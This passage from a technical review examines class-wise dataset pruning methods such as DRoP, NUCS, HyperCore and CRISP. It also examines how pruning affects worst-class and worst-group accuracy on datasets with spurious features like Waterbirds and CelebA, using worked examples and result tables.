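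Take three classes of 1,000 examples with validation accuracies of 95%, 80% and 50%, and a density of 60%. The budget is 1,800 examples. The errors are 5%, 20% and 50%, with an average of 25%, so the raw shares are

0.6 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 12%, 0.6 × 0.20 / 0.25 = 48%, 0.6 × 0.50 / 0.25 = 120%.

The hardest class keeps all 1,000 of its examples, which leaves 200 places in its quota unfilled. The other two classes have errors in the ratio 1 to 4, so they receive 40 and 160 of these places. The three classes therefore keep 16%, 64% and 100% of their examples.

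At 80% density, the hardest class is capped at 100%. Redistributing its excess would raise the middle class to 112%, so that class is capped too, and the easiest class ends with 40%. At 30% density no class reaches the cap, and the shares are 6%, 24% and 60%, from easiest to hardest.

The square-root learning curve from earlier gives a rough idea of what different quotas would do to these three classes. Many difficulty-based rules have the form

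d_k ∝ (1 − r_k)^p,

where a larger p favours hard classes more. Equal shares correspond to p = 0 and DRoP to p = 1. For classes of equal size that are equally common in the test data, the curve gives the lowest average error at p = 2/3 and equal errors at p = 2. The next table applies each rule to the example at 60% density, with the same cap and redistribution. It leaves out the effect of a changed class mix on the boundary.

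| Rule | Examples kept | Predicted errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (p = 0) | 600, 600, 600 | 6.5%, 25.8%, 64.5% | 32.3% |
| Lowest average error (p = 2/3) | 227, 573, 1,000 | 10.5%, 26.4%, 50.0% | 29.0% |
| DRoP (p = 1) | 160, 640, 1,000 | 12.5%, 25.0%, 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Equal errors where possible (p = 2) | 47, 753, 1,000 | 23.0%, 23.0%, 50.0% | 32.0% |

DRoP is close to the rule with the lowest average error here, but it raises the easiest class's error more, to nearly twice its level under equal shares. Trying to equalise the errors does much more harm, because it removes nearly all of the easiest class's examples to improve the middle class by 2 points and cannot improve the hardest class any further.

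In the Gaussian model, DRoP's error-based shares slightly overshoot the ideal mix. The errors are 4.8% for the easy class and 12.1% for the hard one, so DRoP keeps about 2.5 hard examples for every easy one, while the ideal is 2. The errors then become about 11% for the easy class and 8% for the hard one. This lowers the worst-class error from 12.1% to about 11%, but the lowest possible is 9.1%.

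### DRoP's effect on the worst class

Vysogorets and colleagues tested DRoP with the same networks and datasets as the older pruning methods. They trained the query model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, or 16 epochs on CIFAR-100. Longer training brought no benefit, so the quotas take about as much computation as EL2N scores.

The table gives average and then worst-class accuracy, in per cent.

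| Dataset and density | Random pruning | DRoP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full data | 92.8 / 84.8 | – |
| 80% | 91.7 / 82.2 | 91.8 / 84.9 |
| 50% | 89.6 / 80.1 | 89.5 / 85.9 |
| 30% | 86.8 / 75.5 | 86.5 / 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, full data | 70.0 / 35.8 | – |
| 80% | 68.2 / 33.0 | 68.0 / 40.3 |
| 50% | 64.8 / 30.1 | 63.7 / 45.3 |
| 30% | 59.1 / 24.7 | 57.2 / 34.3 |
| TinyImageNet, full data | 61.6 / 17.8 | – |
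| 80% | 59.7 / 17.3 | 58.1 / 16.9 |
| 50% | 53.6 / 10.0 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
| 30% | 47.8 / 8.7 | 45.8 / 16.2 |

Worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% with all of CIFAR-100 to 45.3% with half of it (the paper's text gives 45.4%). The text reports a loss of under 6% in average accuracy, but the detailed results show a drop of 6.3 points, from 70.0% to 63.7%.

Most of that drop comes from having half as much data. Random pruning to the same size lowers the average to 64.8%, and the quotas lower it by another 1.1 points while raising accuracy on the worst class by 15.2 points. An engineer who has to prune anyway loses only 1.1 points on average by using quotas, but one who could train on all the data would lose the full amount.

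The benefit is largest at moderate densities. At 50% density, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was higher than with full-data training on all three datasets. At 30%, it was lower on all three, though still much higher than with random pruning. Pruning to 30% removes examples from the hard classes too, and this shortage lowers their accuracy.

A gain of 15 points is well beyond the noise of about 3 points expected in the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the 0.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 at 80% density could be noise. Vysogorets and colleagues also found that DRoP kept its advantage with the network of 125 million parameters.

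### Separating the quotas from the choice of examples

DRoP makes two changes to ordinary score-based pruning, since it sets quotas and also chooses at random within them. Vysogorets and colleagues separated these by applying DRoP's quotas to other methods. Here are the average and worst-class accuracies for CIFAR-100 at 50% density, in per cent:

| Choice of examples | Method's own class counts | DRoP's quotas |
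|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8 / 30.1 | 63.7 / 45.3 |
| Highest forgetting counts | 65.2 / 34.0 | 64.8 / 34.0 |
| Highest GraNd scores | 58.5 / 31.7 | 55.9 / 30.1 |

DRoP's quotas improve worst-class accuracy a lot when examples within each class are chosen at random, but very little otherwise. Averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and density, switching to these quotas raised worst-class accuracy by 7.1 points with random choice, 1.9 with the forgetting count and 0.2 with GraNd. With GraNd, the switch lowered worst-class accuracy in four of the nine combinations.

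One reason is that the forgetting count and GraNd already remove more images from the easy classes, so DRoP's quotas change their class counts less. But this can't explain the difference between the rows in the right-hand column, where every method has the same class counts. There, choosing the images with the highest GraNd scores instead of random ones lowers accuracy by 15 points on the worst class and 8 points on average. If a method keeps only the hardest half of a class's images, the class loses its typical ones, and a larger quota restores them only if it extends beyond the hard images.

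As noted earlier, random images often did better than those chosen by GraNd or the forgetting count when the class counts were the same. This also suggests that quotas work best when the images within each class are chosen at random. An engineer who adds DRoP's quotas to a pipeline that keeps the hardest images should therefore not expect the published gains.

Random choice may not be the best way to select examples within a class, though. It beat two methods that keep the hardest examples, and such methods are known to do badly at low density. Vysogorets and colleagues did not combine the quotas with a method such as CCS that also keeps easy examples.

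### Long-tailed data and reweighting the loss

To test DRoP on unequal classes, Vysogorets and colleagues removed images from TinyImageNet so that class k kept a fraction μ^(k−1) of its images. They chose μ to make the largest class 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. In all three versions, DRoP beat EL2N on average accuracy and on the measures of classification bias. It also nearly always reduced the bias compared with training on the whole imbalanced set.

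EL2N often does worse than random pruning at low density, so this comparison doesn't show that error-based quotas beat equal numbers per class, or even equal shares, on long-tailed data.

DRoP also only partly corrects an imbalance, because it sets the share of each class to keep, not the number of images. Suppose the largest class has 500 images and an error of 40%, and the smallest has 25 images and an error of 90%. Before any cap, the small class keeps 2.25 times as large a share of its images, which reduces the size ratio from 20 to about 9. Full balance would need an error ratio of 20, which is impossible here because the large class has an error of 40% and no error can exceed 100%. DRoP is meant to favor classes with high error, so a small class that the model already classifies well gets no special treatment.

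Another option is to keep all the data and change the training loss. Class-wise Difficulty Based Weighted loss (CDB-W) multiplies each example's loss by its class's validation error, 1 − r_k, and recalculates these weights after every epoch. In the three-class example, the weights would start in the ratio 1:4:10, the same as DRoP's raw shares.

On the full CIFAR-100, CDB-W raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points over ordinary training, while DRoP raised it by 9.5 points with half of the data. DRoP's larger gain is surprising at first, because CDB-W has twice as much data to learn from and the two methods affect the loss in similar ways. Keeping a random tenth of a class cuts the class's total loss in each epoch to about a tenth, as would giving every example a weight of 0.1.

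The weights may have less effect because the network fits most of its training examples almost perfectly, so there is little loss left to reweight. Removing examples changes what the network can fit. In the extreme case of the maximum-margin classifier described earlier, class weights do not affect the boundary, but removing majority examples does. CDB-W's weights also become more equal as the weak classes improve, whereas DRoP fixes its quotas before the final run.

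Vysogorets and colleagues also trained with CDB-W on datasets pruned by EL2N. The weights kept classification bias near its full-data level at every density but did not improve on that level. DRoP did better, even when EL2N chose the examples within DRoP's quotas.

They tested CDB-W in its simplest form and describe their comparison with such methods as limited. Someone able to train on the full dataset may still prefer reweighting, because it avoids the loss of average accuracy that comes with a smaller dataset.

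### Quotas from average difficulty

DRoP needs labelled validation images. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection (NUCS), which instead sets its quotas from the difficulty scores of the training examples. It measures each class's difficulty by its average EL2N score and gives harder classes a larger share.

NUCS uses a winsorized average, which means it first replaces the most extreme scores with less extreme ones. Suppose a class has 97 images with a score of 0.2 and three mislabelled ones with a score of 1.4. The plain average is 0.236. If the method lowers the three highest scores to the next highest value, the average is 0.2, and the wrong labels no longer make the class look harder.

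Within each class, NUCS keeps a continuous stretch of the difficulty ranking, called a window. To place the window, it fits a simple linear model to the images in each candidate window, using features from a pretrained network, and tests that model on the whole training set. The window with the best result becomes the pruned set. This takes far less computation than training a full network on every candidate window.

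The case for NUCS rests on its experiments, because its theoretical basis is weak. In the derivation in the April 2025 text, the class with the higher variance is the easier one. This conflicts with the paper's own conclusion and with the Gaussian model of Vysogorets and colleagues, in which that class is harder.

The gains in those experiments were small on balanced data and larger on long-tailed data. The next table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The long-tailed training sets have the tenfold difference in class size mentioned earlier, but the test sets are balanced.

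| Dataset and density | Random | EL2N | CCS | NUCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 92.2 | 88.8 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 69.6 | 32.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, 5% | 73.9 | 45.5 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, 10% | 41.4 | 16.6 | 44.0 | 50.5 |

In long-tailed data, rare classes have few training examples but count as much as any other class in the test. If they have high difficulty scores, as they did in this group's earlier EL2N measurements, a difficulty-based quota also brings the training set closer to the test set's class balance. Average accuracy then improves even if the method doesn't particularly help hard classes of ordinary size.

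To isolate the effect of the quotas, Zhang and colleagues compared NUCS with a version that keeps the same share of every class. Both versions chose their windows by grid search. NUCS's difficulty-based quotas gave higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, long-tailed CIFAR-10 and Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dish.

DRoP's quotas had the opposite effect, slightly lowering average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons with random pruning. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk when they criticize DRoP. The two results may be compatible, because average EL2N scores probably differ less between classes than error rates do, which would make NUCS's quotas milder than DRoP's. On the square-root curve, a rule milder than DRoP's also gives the best average. NUCS also starts from pretrained networks, which need fewer examples of each easy class. Since the results are averages, they don't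 show whether NUCS protects the worst class as well as DRoP does.

### Conflicting results on equal shares

Zhang and colleagues also found that equal shares did worse than class-agnostic selection on CIFAR-10. Sundar, Keskin and colleagues, in *Prune Then Distill*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They pruned datasets as a first step towards distillation, which condenses a dataset into a few synthetic examples. Although they also worked with recordings of spoken commands, their comparison of equal shares with a single ranking used only images. These are the average accuracies of small networks at 10% density, in per cent:

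| Dataset | Random | EL2N, single ranking | EL2N, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 73.96 | 73.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 45.27 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 13.14 | 26.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the only dataset both teams tested this way, their results largely agree, with equal shares bringing no gain in either experiment. The large gains came on datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Sundar and colleagues explain this by the number of images per class. At 10% density, CIFAR-10 keeps an average of 500 images per class. The other two datasets keep 50, so a class in them that loses more than its share soon has very few.

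But their measurements suggest that balance is only part of the explanation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the class mix before and after pruning. It was 0.0009 for CIFAR-10, 0.008 for CIFAR-100 and 0.044 for TinyImageNet. If these figures describe the 10% subsets, the first two are about what a random 10% sample would produce. On CIFAR-100, a typical class would have had between 44 and 56 images instead of exactly 50, a difference that could hardly lower accuracy by 9 points. The figure for TinyImageNet is about five times what chance would produce, so chance alone doesn't explain the imbalance there.

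The choice of examples within classes may account for much of the rest. Sundar and colleagues kept the images between the 70th and 80th percentiles of EL2N in each class, rather than the hardest tenth, to avoid wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, that band gave the best accuracy of the ten they tried. They don't say whether the version with a single ranking used the same band. If it kept the highest scores instead, the comparison mixes the effect of equal shares with that of skipping the hardest images. The second effect can be large, since keeping the hardest images in each class of CIFAR-10 gave results close to guessing in Liu and Han's experiment.

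Equal shares are probably a safe default when a single cutoff would leave some classes almost empty. This fits the gains that Tsai and colleagues measured on network traffic, where classes differ much more in difficulty. When every class keeps plenty of examples, a single keep-hardest ranking can do slightly better than equal shares because it keeps more examples from the harder classes. A keep-easiest ranking keeps fewer examples from those classes, so equal shares should improve on it more.

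### Separate cutoffs for each class

*HyperCore* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate cutoff for each class, which determines how many examples are kept, whereas a quota sets that number directly. For each class, it trains a small network to place images of that class near the origin of its embedding space and all other images far away. An image's distance from the origin then measures how atypical it is of its class.

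The cutoff is the radius τ that maximises Youden's J, a statistic for judging diagnostic tests:

J(τ) = (share of the class's images within τ) − (share of all other images within τ).

Suppose that one radius contains 95% of a class and 4% of everything else, while a smaller one contains 85% and 1%. J is higher for the larger radius (0.91 versus 0.84), so the method keeps 95% of the class. For a class that overlaps with others, the larger radius might contain 95% of the class and 30% of everything else, and the smaller one 80% and 12%. J is then higher for the smaller radius (0.68 versus 0.65), so the method keeps only 80% of the class.

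HyperCore can therefore remove more from exactly the classes that DRoP would protect. It treats images in the overlap as probable errors, whereas DRoP treats the class as one that needs more data. Which is right depends on the labels. Moser and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and compared training on everything with training on the selected images:

| Wrong labels | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, HyperCore | Images removed |
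|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 29.4% |
| 40% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 50.5% |

The method adapts well to the amount of noise and removes almost nothing from clean data. But with 10% wrong labels, it discarded correctly labelled images amounting to at least 6.4% of the dataset. If these were concentrated in a few hard classes, the average accuracy would hardly show it.

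When an engineer instead sets a fixed density, HyperCore keeps the most typical images of each class in equal shares. On clean CIFAR-10, this did better than random selection at densities of 1% and below but worse from 5% upwards. At 10% density, it reached 71.1% accuracy, against 75.7% for random selection. Moser and colleagues warn that the learned boundaries may be poor for classes with very little data. Youden's J also gives equal weight to losing a good example and including a bad one, which is a doubtful assumption for a rare disease.

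### Pruning only the majority class

In fraud detection, the rare class is small enough to keep in full. *CRISP* (Mohanty, Rustandi and Sheibani, 2026) prunes only the common class. The paper tests this on tables of transactions and advertisements, using decision trees rather than neural networks.

CRISP trains a small model that gives each legitimate transaction a fraud score p. It converts this score to an importance of 2p − p² and sorts the transactions into ten strata of equal size. The number of transactions it keeps from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's average importance, so those that look most like fraud get the largest share, but the obviously harmless ones are still represented.

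CRISP removed 95% of the legitimate transactions from one dataset of about 25 million transactions. This left 1.70 million rows and raised the fraudulent share from 1.9% to about 28%. To compensate for this shift, CRISP weights each legitimate transaction it keeps by the inverse of its probability of being selected, capped at 20.

Mohanty and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks fraudulent transactions above legitimate ones. At this level of pruning, CRISP retained 99.7% of the full-data average precision, compared with 94.2% for random pruning of the majority class. In separate runs, removing the weights lowered the retained share from 99.2% to 97.4%. CRISP also did best at every pruning rate on 85 million rows of advertising data. On a smaller set of synthetic fraud data, the ranking of the methods changed with the pruning rate.

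Random pruning also kept every fraudulent transaction in these experiments. The results therefore support CRISP's method of choosing majority examples, but they don't show whether keeping the whole rare class helps.

Capping the weights at 20 also corrects only part of the distortion. If CRISP removes 99.4% of the majority class, the remaining examples would need an average weight of about 167 to make up for those removed, so a cap of 20 restores at most 12% of the class's original weight. A model trained this way would overestimate the probability of the rare class. This would not show up in average precision, which depends only on the order of the predictions.

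Keeping every rare example works only if the rare class is small enough to leave room in the budget for other classes. It also doesn't control how pruning affects subgroups within the majority class. Mohanty and colleagues advise users to check whether the high-score strata contain too many transactions from particular regions or payment methods.

### Noisy accuracies, bad labels and the cost to easy classes

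Noise in measured validation accuracy makes the quotas based on it noisy too, and the effect can be severe for easy classes. With 50 validation images and a true error of 30%, the standard error of 6.5 points calculated earlier could easily make a quota a fifth too large or too small. For a class with a true error of 5%, the quota would typically be off by more than half. Such a class has an 8% chance of having no validation errors, in which case DRoP's formula would give it a quota of zero.

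A simple safeguard is to add one error and one correct answer to every class before calculating the quotas. A class with no errors in 50 images would then count as having an error of 1/52, or 1.9%. A floor like that of Sorscher and colleagues would also keep such a class from being deleted. DRoP's results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with only about 50 and 25 validation images per class, suggest that the method can work despite noisy error estimates. The query model's short training probably helps, because fewer classes reach perfect accuracy.

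Updating the quotas during training makes them less dependent on any single measurement. Hassan and colleagues recalculate each class's share in every epoch from its total loss, and they report better worst-class accuracy than other methods at all pruning rates. If an easy class receives too few examples in one epoch, its loss should rise and its share should recover. But the method needs the whole dataset throughout training, so it saves computing time but not storage.

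Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because they can raise a class's error even when the class doesn't need more data. Suppose that 20% of a class's labels are wrong in both the training and the validation set. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured error of 20%, and DRoP would give the class four times the share of one with an error of 5%. Random choice keeps the proportion of wrong labels at 20%, whereas keep-hardest would raise it. NUCS's winsorized average helps little, since it adjusts only the most extreme scores. An engineer could remove doubtful examples with a method such as HyperCore before setting the quotas, but someone would have to check that the filter isn't discarding a hard class's unusual images.

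Even with correct labels, part of a class's error may be unavoidable, for instance because some images are too blurred to identify. The ideal quota therefore depends on how fast a class's error would fall with more data, not on how high the error is. Training the query model on two or three random subsets of different sizes would give a rough estimate of this rate for each class, but it would take more computation.

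The changed class mix matters most when most cases in practice come from the easy classes. Suppose the easiest class in the three-class example makes up 90% of those cases and the other two make up 5% each. On the same learning curve, the overall error is 10.3% with equal shares and 15.0% with DRoP's quotas. Weighting the kept examples to restore the original mix, as CRISP does, would reduce this extra error but also undo part of the shift that helps the hard classes.

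Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how common each class is and how much harm its errors do. In the example, DRoP prevents 14.5 errors per hundred cases of the hardest class and adds 6 per hundred cases of the easiest. If the two classes are equally common, this is a clear gain. If the easiest class makes up 90% of cases, DRoP adds more than seven errors in that class for every one it prevents in the hardest, which is justified only if errors in the hardest class do much more harm.

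## Groups within classes and data without group labels

Class quotas don't protect the groups within a class. Pruning can leave the classes perfectly balanced and still remove every member of one group.

Even random pruning, which on average removes the same share of every group, can greatly reduce accuracy on a small group while average accuracy barely changes. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained networks on random subsets of the Waterbirds dataset mentioned earlier. Training on a random tenth of the data instead of all of it lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 96.7%, but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 81.2% to 62.2%.

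### Spurious features and the bias level

The makers of Waterbirds pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes, mostly matching ones. The training set has four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Researchers use the term "bias-conflicting" for the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird, and "bias-aligning" for the rest. A random tenth of the dataset contains only about six water birds on land.

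Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues studied how pruning affects such groups in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They measure the strength of a spurious feature with the bias level:

bias level = max P(a | y) / P(a).

Here y is a class, a is a value of the spurious feature, and the maximum is over all combinations of the two. In Waterbirds, 95.0% of water birds are on water, but only 25.9% of all images show water, so the bias level is 0.950/0.259, or 3.67. If every class had the same mix of backgrounds, the bias level would be 1.

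The bias level also depends on the class mix, so it is easy to misread. If an engineer randomly keeps equal numbers of land birds and water birds, half of the images show water and the bias level drops to 1.9, even though 5% of each class is still bias-conflicting. With two equally large classes and two backgrounds, the highest possible bias level is 2, which occurs when one group is missing.

This upper limit matters for one of the paper's conclusions. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected 10% of Waterbirds with the cluster-based score of Sorscher and colleagues. The bias level was between 1.89 and 2.00, depending on which part of the ranking they kept, compared with 1.87 for a random subset. They describe these levels as similar. They are close on this scale, but in a subset of about 480 images, a bias level of 2.00 is possible only if one of the bias-conflicting groups has no images left.

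### Ten datasets with balanced classes

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five scores and five selection policies on ten datasets with known spurious features. Three of the scores come from a model's behaviour in training (EL2N, the forgetting count and the uncertainty of the prediction). The other two measure how far an image's embedding is from the nearest cluster centre or from the centre of its class. The policies were to keep the hardest examples, keep the easiest, keep the middle of the ranking, sample from 50 strata as in CCS, or select at random. They made the classes in every subset as equal in size as the data allowed.

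They also included a group-balanced random subset, which requires group labels. It takes equal numbers of examples from each group within a class, or as close to equal as the smallest groups allow.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) at 40% density, using EL2N scores. UrbanCars contains images of urban and country cars with misleading backgrounds, misleading objects beside the car, or both. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. CivilComments contains online comments in which a mention of a group such as women or Muslims correlates with the label "toxic". MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and its spurious feature is a negation word such as "never".

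| Dataset | Random | Keep-hardest | Keep-easiest | Group-balanced random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| UrbanCars, objects | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.6 |
| UrbanCars, backgrounds | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 64.0 |
| UrbanCars, both | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 50.4 |
| NICO (objects in six settings) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
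| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Keep-easiest did worse than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 95.2%, close to the 96.6% of random selection, so its worst-group accuracy of 30.2% would have been hard to detect from the average. Keep-hardest did better than random selection on six datasets, the same on one and worse on three.

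The usual pattern occurs because EL2N tends to give bias-conflicting examples high scores, so keep-hardest keeps more of them than random selection does, and keep-easiest keeps fewer. Scores based on embeddings were much less informative about these groups on realistic data. On UrbanCars with misleading objects, 5.0% of the images are bias-conflicting. When Dharmasiri and colleagues used distance from the class centre to identify them, the average precision was 5.2%, hardly better than chance. With the forgetting count, it was 13.8%.

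They conclude that embedding scores are less likely to make bias worse by accident. This holds better for the bias level than for accuracy. On 10% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the cluster-based score ranged from 23.9% to 55.9% across the selection policies.

Balancing the classes in Waterbirds does not ensure good accuracy on every group. At 60% density, a balanced subset would need 1,438 water birds, but the dataset has only 1,113, so every policy keeps all of them and the policies can differ only in which land birds they keep. Worst-group accuracy was 67.3% with random selection and 26.5% with keep-easiest. The easiest land birds are mostly on land, so keep-easiest probably dropped nearly all of the 184 land birds on water, and the model could then treat water as a reliable sign of a water bird.

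The same arithmetic helps explain why group balancing works so well. At 40% density, each class in Waterbirds gets 959 images. Random selection includes about 48 water birds on land and 48 land birds on water, whereas group-balanced selection keeps all 56 and all 184. The 144 extra bias-conflicting images raise worst-group accuracy by 25 points. Worst-group accuracy also rose as the group-balanced subsets shrank, from 77.6% at 60% density to 83.3% at 40% and 88.6% at 10%. From about 15% density upwards, these subsets already contain every bias-conflicting image, so enlarging them can only add images in which the background matches the bird.

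### Why the order reverses on CelebA

In CelebA, the model sorts faces into blond and not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 38.3% with keep-hardest and 79.0% with keep-easiest, even though keep-hardest should protect blond men if they have high scores.

Class balancing helps explain this. At 40% density, each class has room for about 32,500 images, but only about 24,000 show blond people, so every policy keeps all the blond men. The results therefore depend entirely on which non-blond faces remain. Keep-hardest retains people with light brown hair and others whom the query model misclassified as blond. Training on these faces presumably makes the model less likely to predict "blond", which lowers accuracy most for blond men because they are already the least typical blonds. Keep-easiest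 removes the ambiguous faces, so the model is more likely to predict "blond".

The average accuracies fit this explanation. About 85% of the training images are not blond, and the paper weights the average accordingly. The average was 94.9% with keep-hardest and 88.0% with keep-easiest, as one would expect if the keep-easiest model wrongly labelled many people blond. The test set has 180 blond men, and the worst-group accuracies for random selection and keep-hardest match 106 and 69 correct answers out of 180. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives keep-easiest's worst-group accuracy of 79.0%, so some other group must have become the worst.

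With 180 test images, the standard error is about 3.7 points, and differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Dharmasiri and colleagues give no error bars, and models trained on their random subsets of CelebA had worst-group accuracies of 47.2%, 75.6%, 58.9% and 73.3% at 5%, 10%, 40% and 60% density, with no steady trend. The size of any one gap is therefore doubtful, but keep-easiest beat keep-hardest at all four densities, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance.

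### Very small training sets

Keep-hardest loses its advantage when little data remains, even though its subsets still have the lowest bias levels. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, for EL2N at 5% density.

| Dataset | Random | Keep-hardest | Keep-easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.7 (95.3) | 31.9 (85.2) | 24.8 (94.8) |
| MetaShift | 55.4 (85.4) | 6.2 (33.0) | 50.3 (83.0) |
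| CivilComments | 66.6 (77.3) | 7.2 (11.1) | 29.6 (56.0) |
| MultiNLI | 32.5 (69.4) | 3.2 (17.5) | 37.7 (64.4) |

MetaShift and CivilComments have two classes, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An average accuracy of 11.1% means the model learned nearly the opposite of the correct rule. Ayed and Hayou's logistic regression also did this when pruning kept only the examples with unlikely labels. Too little training can't be the cause, because Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed. At 5% density, the network went through the Waterbirds subset 2,000 times.

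They then used group labels to build subsets that had identical group counts but differed in difficulty, taking each group's hardest examples, its easiest or a random sample. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars with misleading objects, choosing the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy no better than random sampling did, and often worse. The bias level was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the difference.

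This is probably because a group's highest-scoring images may be mislabeled or show birds so unusual that they teach the model little about the others. A few such images do little harm in a large subset but can dominate a small one. At densities of 5% and above, all three versions keep all 56 images of water birds on land, so any difference between them must come from the other three groups.

Where keep-hardest had failed badly, such as on Waterbirds at 2% and 5% density, dropping the hardest 3% of examples first helped. So did stratified sampling and keeping the middle of the ranking. But on Waterbirds at 10% density, keeping the middle gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for keep-hardest.

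Fazla and Hashemi repeated several of these tests on four of the datasets, with three seeds each, and found a similar turning point. On MetaShift at 10% density, worst-group accuracy was 35.2% with keep-hardest by EL2N and 66.0% with random selection. At 20% density, keep-hardest reached 77.6% and random selection 67.4%. On Waterbirds, keep-hardest reached 88.1% on the worst group even at 10% density. Fazla and Hashemi gave small classes more weight in the loss instead of equalising the class sizes, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study's 68.5%.

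Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest that people without group labels prefer the hardest examples, but keep enough of them that average accuracy is at least as good as with a random subset of the same size. Their own results only partly support this rule. An engineer following it would have rejected keep-hardest at 40% density on CivilComments and MultiNLI, where its average accuracy was below that of random selection. On CelebA, the engineer would have accepted keep-hardest because its average accuracy was 1.5 points higher than random selection's, but its worst-group accuracy was 20.6 points lower.

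### Why difficulty scores follow the background

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a network on Waterbirds and fed it birds and backgrounds separately, its response to the background developed much sooner than its response to the bird. They also showed that removing backgrounds from the training data can change an image's EL2N score a lot. A common-looking bird can therefore get a higher score than an unusual one only because of its background.

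They analyse this with a simplified network that has separate parameters for the bird and the background. Let β_c be the strength of the core feature (the bird), β_s the strength of the spurious feature (the background), and α the share of bias-aligning examples. The margin of an example is positive when the model leans towards the correct label. At the start of training, margins grow at these rates:

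- bias-aligning examples: ½ [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)]
- bias-conflicting examples: ½ [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)].

If β_s(2α − 1) is greater than β_c, the second rate is negative, so the model at first gets worse at bias-conflicting examples. For a while, every bias-conflicting example has an expected loss above log 2, the loss of an even guess, and every bias-aligning example has an expected loss below it. During that time, a loss cutoff at log 2 would separate the groups perfectly, however easy or hard the birds were to classify.

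With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird for this to happen. With α = 0.75, the background must be twice as strong, and with α = 0.5 the effect never occurs. The proof applies to the start of training in extremely wide networks, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in a real network.

The same tendency can disadvantage small groups even when a model is trained on all the data, so full-data training is not a neutral standard for them. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) show that when data contain a large and a small group, a model trained on all of the data can end up close to one that ignores the features specific to the small group.

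### Selecting examples without group labels

Two scores might separate the bird from the background if a single score mixes them up. Fazla and Hashemi train two networks. The first trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch they give more weight to the examples it already predicts well, which exaggerates its reliance on the background. They then freeze it and, while training the second network, add the logarithms of the two networks' outputs, so the second has to learn what the first fails to predict. An example's average loss in the first network measures the difficulty of its background, and its average loss in the second measures the difficulty of the bird.

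To choose a subset, they split the examples into two clusters by their losses in the first network. The high-loss cluster should contain most of the bias-conflicting examples, and they keep all of it if it fits in the subset. They fill the remaining places from the other cluster using the second score. At densities of 40% or more, they take the easiest birds, and at lower densities they usually sample across the range of difficulty.

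These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent. The last two columns compare this selection with one that uses group labels to choose bias-conflicting images first.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Two-network selection, 10% | Bias-conflicting first, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 1.8 | 83.4 | 71.7 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
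| UrbanCars, backgrounds | 66.0 | 51.1 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

Training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, gave better worst-group accuracy than training on all of it, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The method's apparent lead over selection with group labels is less certain. On the coloured digits, the result for selection with group labels had a standard deviation of almost 14 points over three seeds. On MetaShift, a 10% subset holds 180 images, fewer than the 300 bias-conflicting images available. Selection with group labels takes those first, so it fills the subset with them and reverses the correlation. At 20% density, where both kinds of image fit, selection with group labels led by 80.8% to 76.9%.

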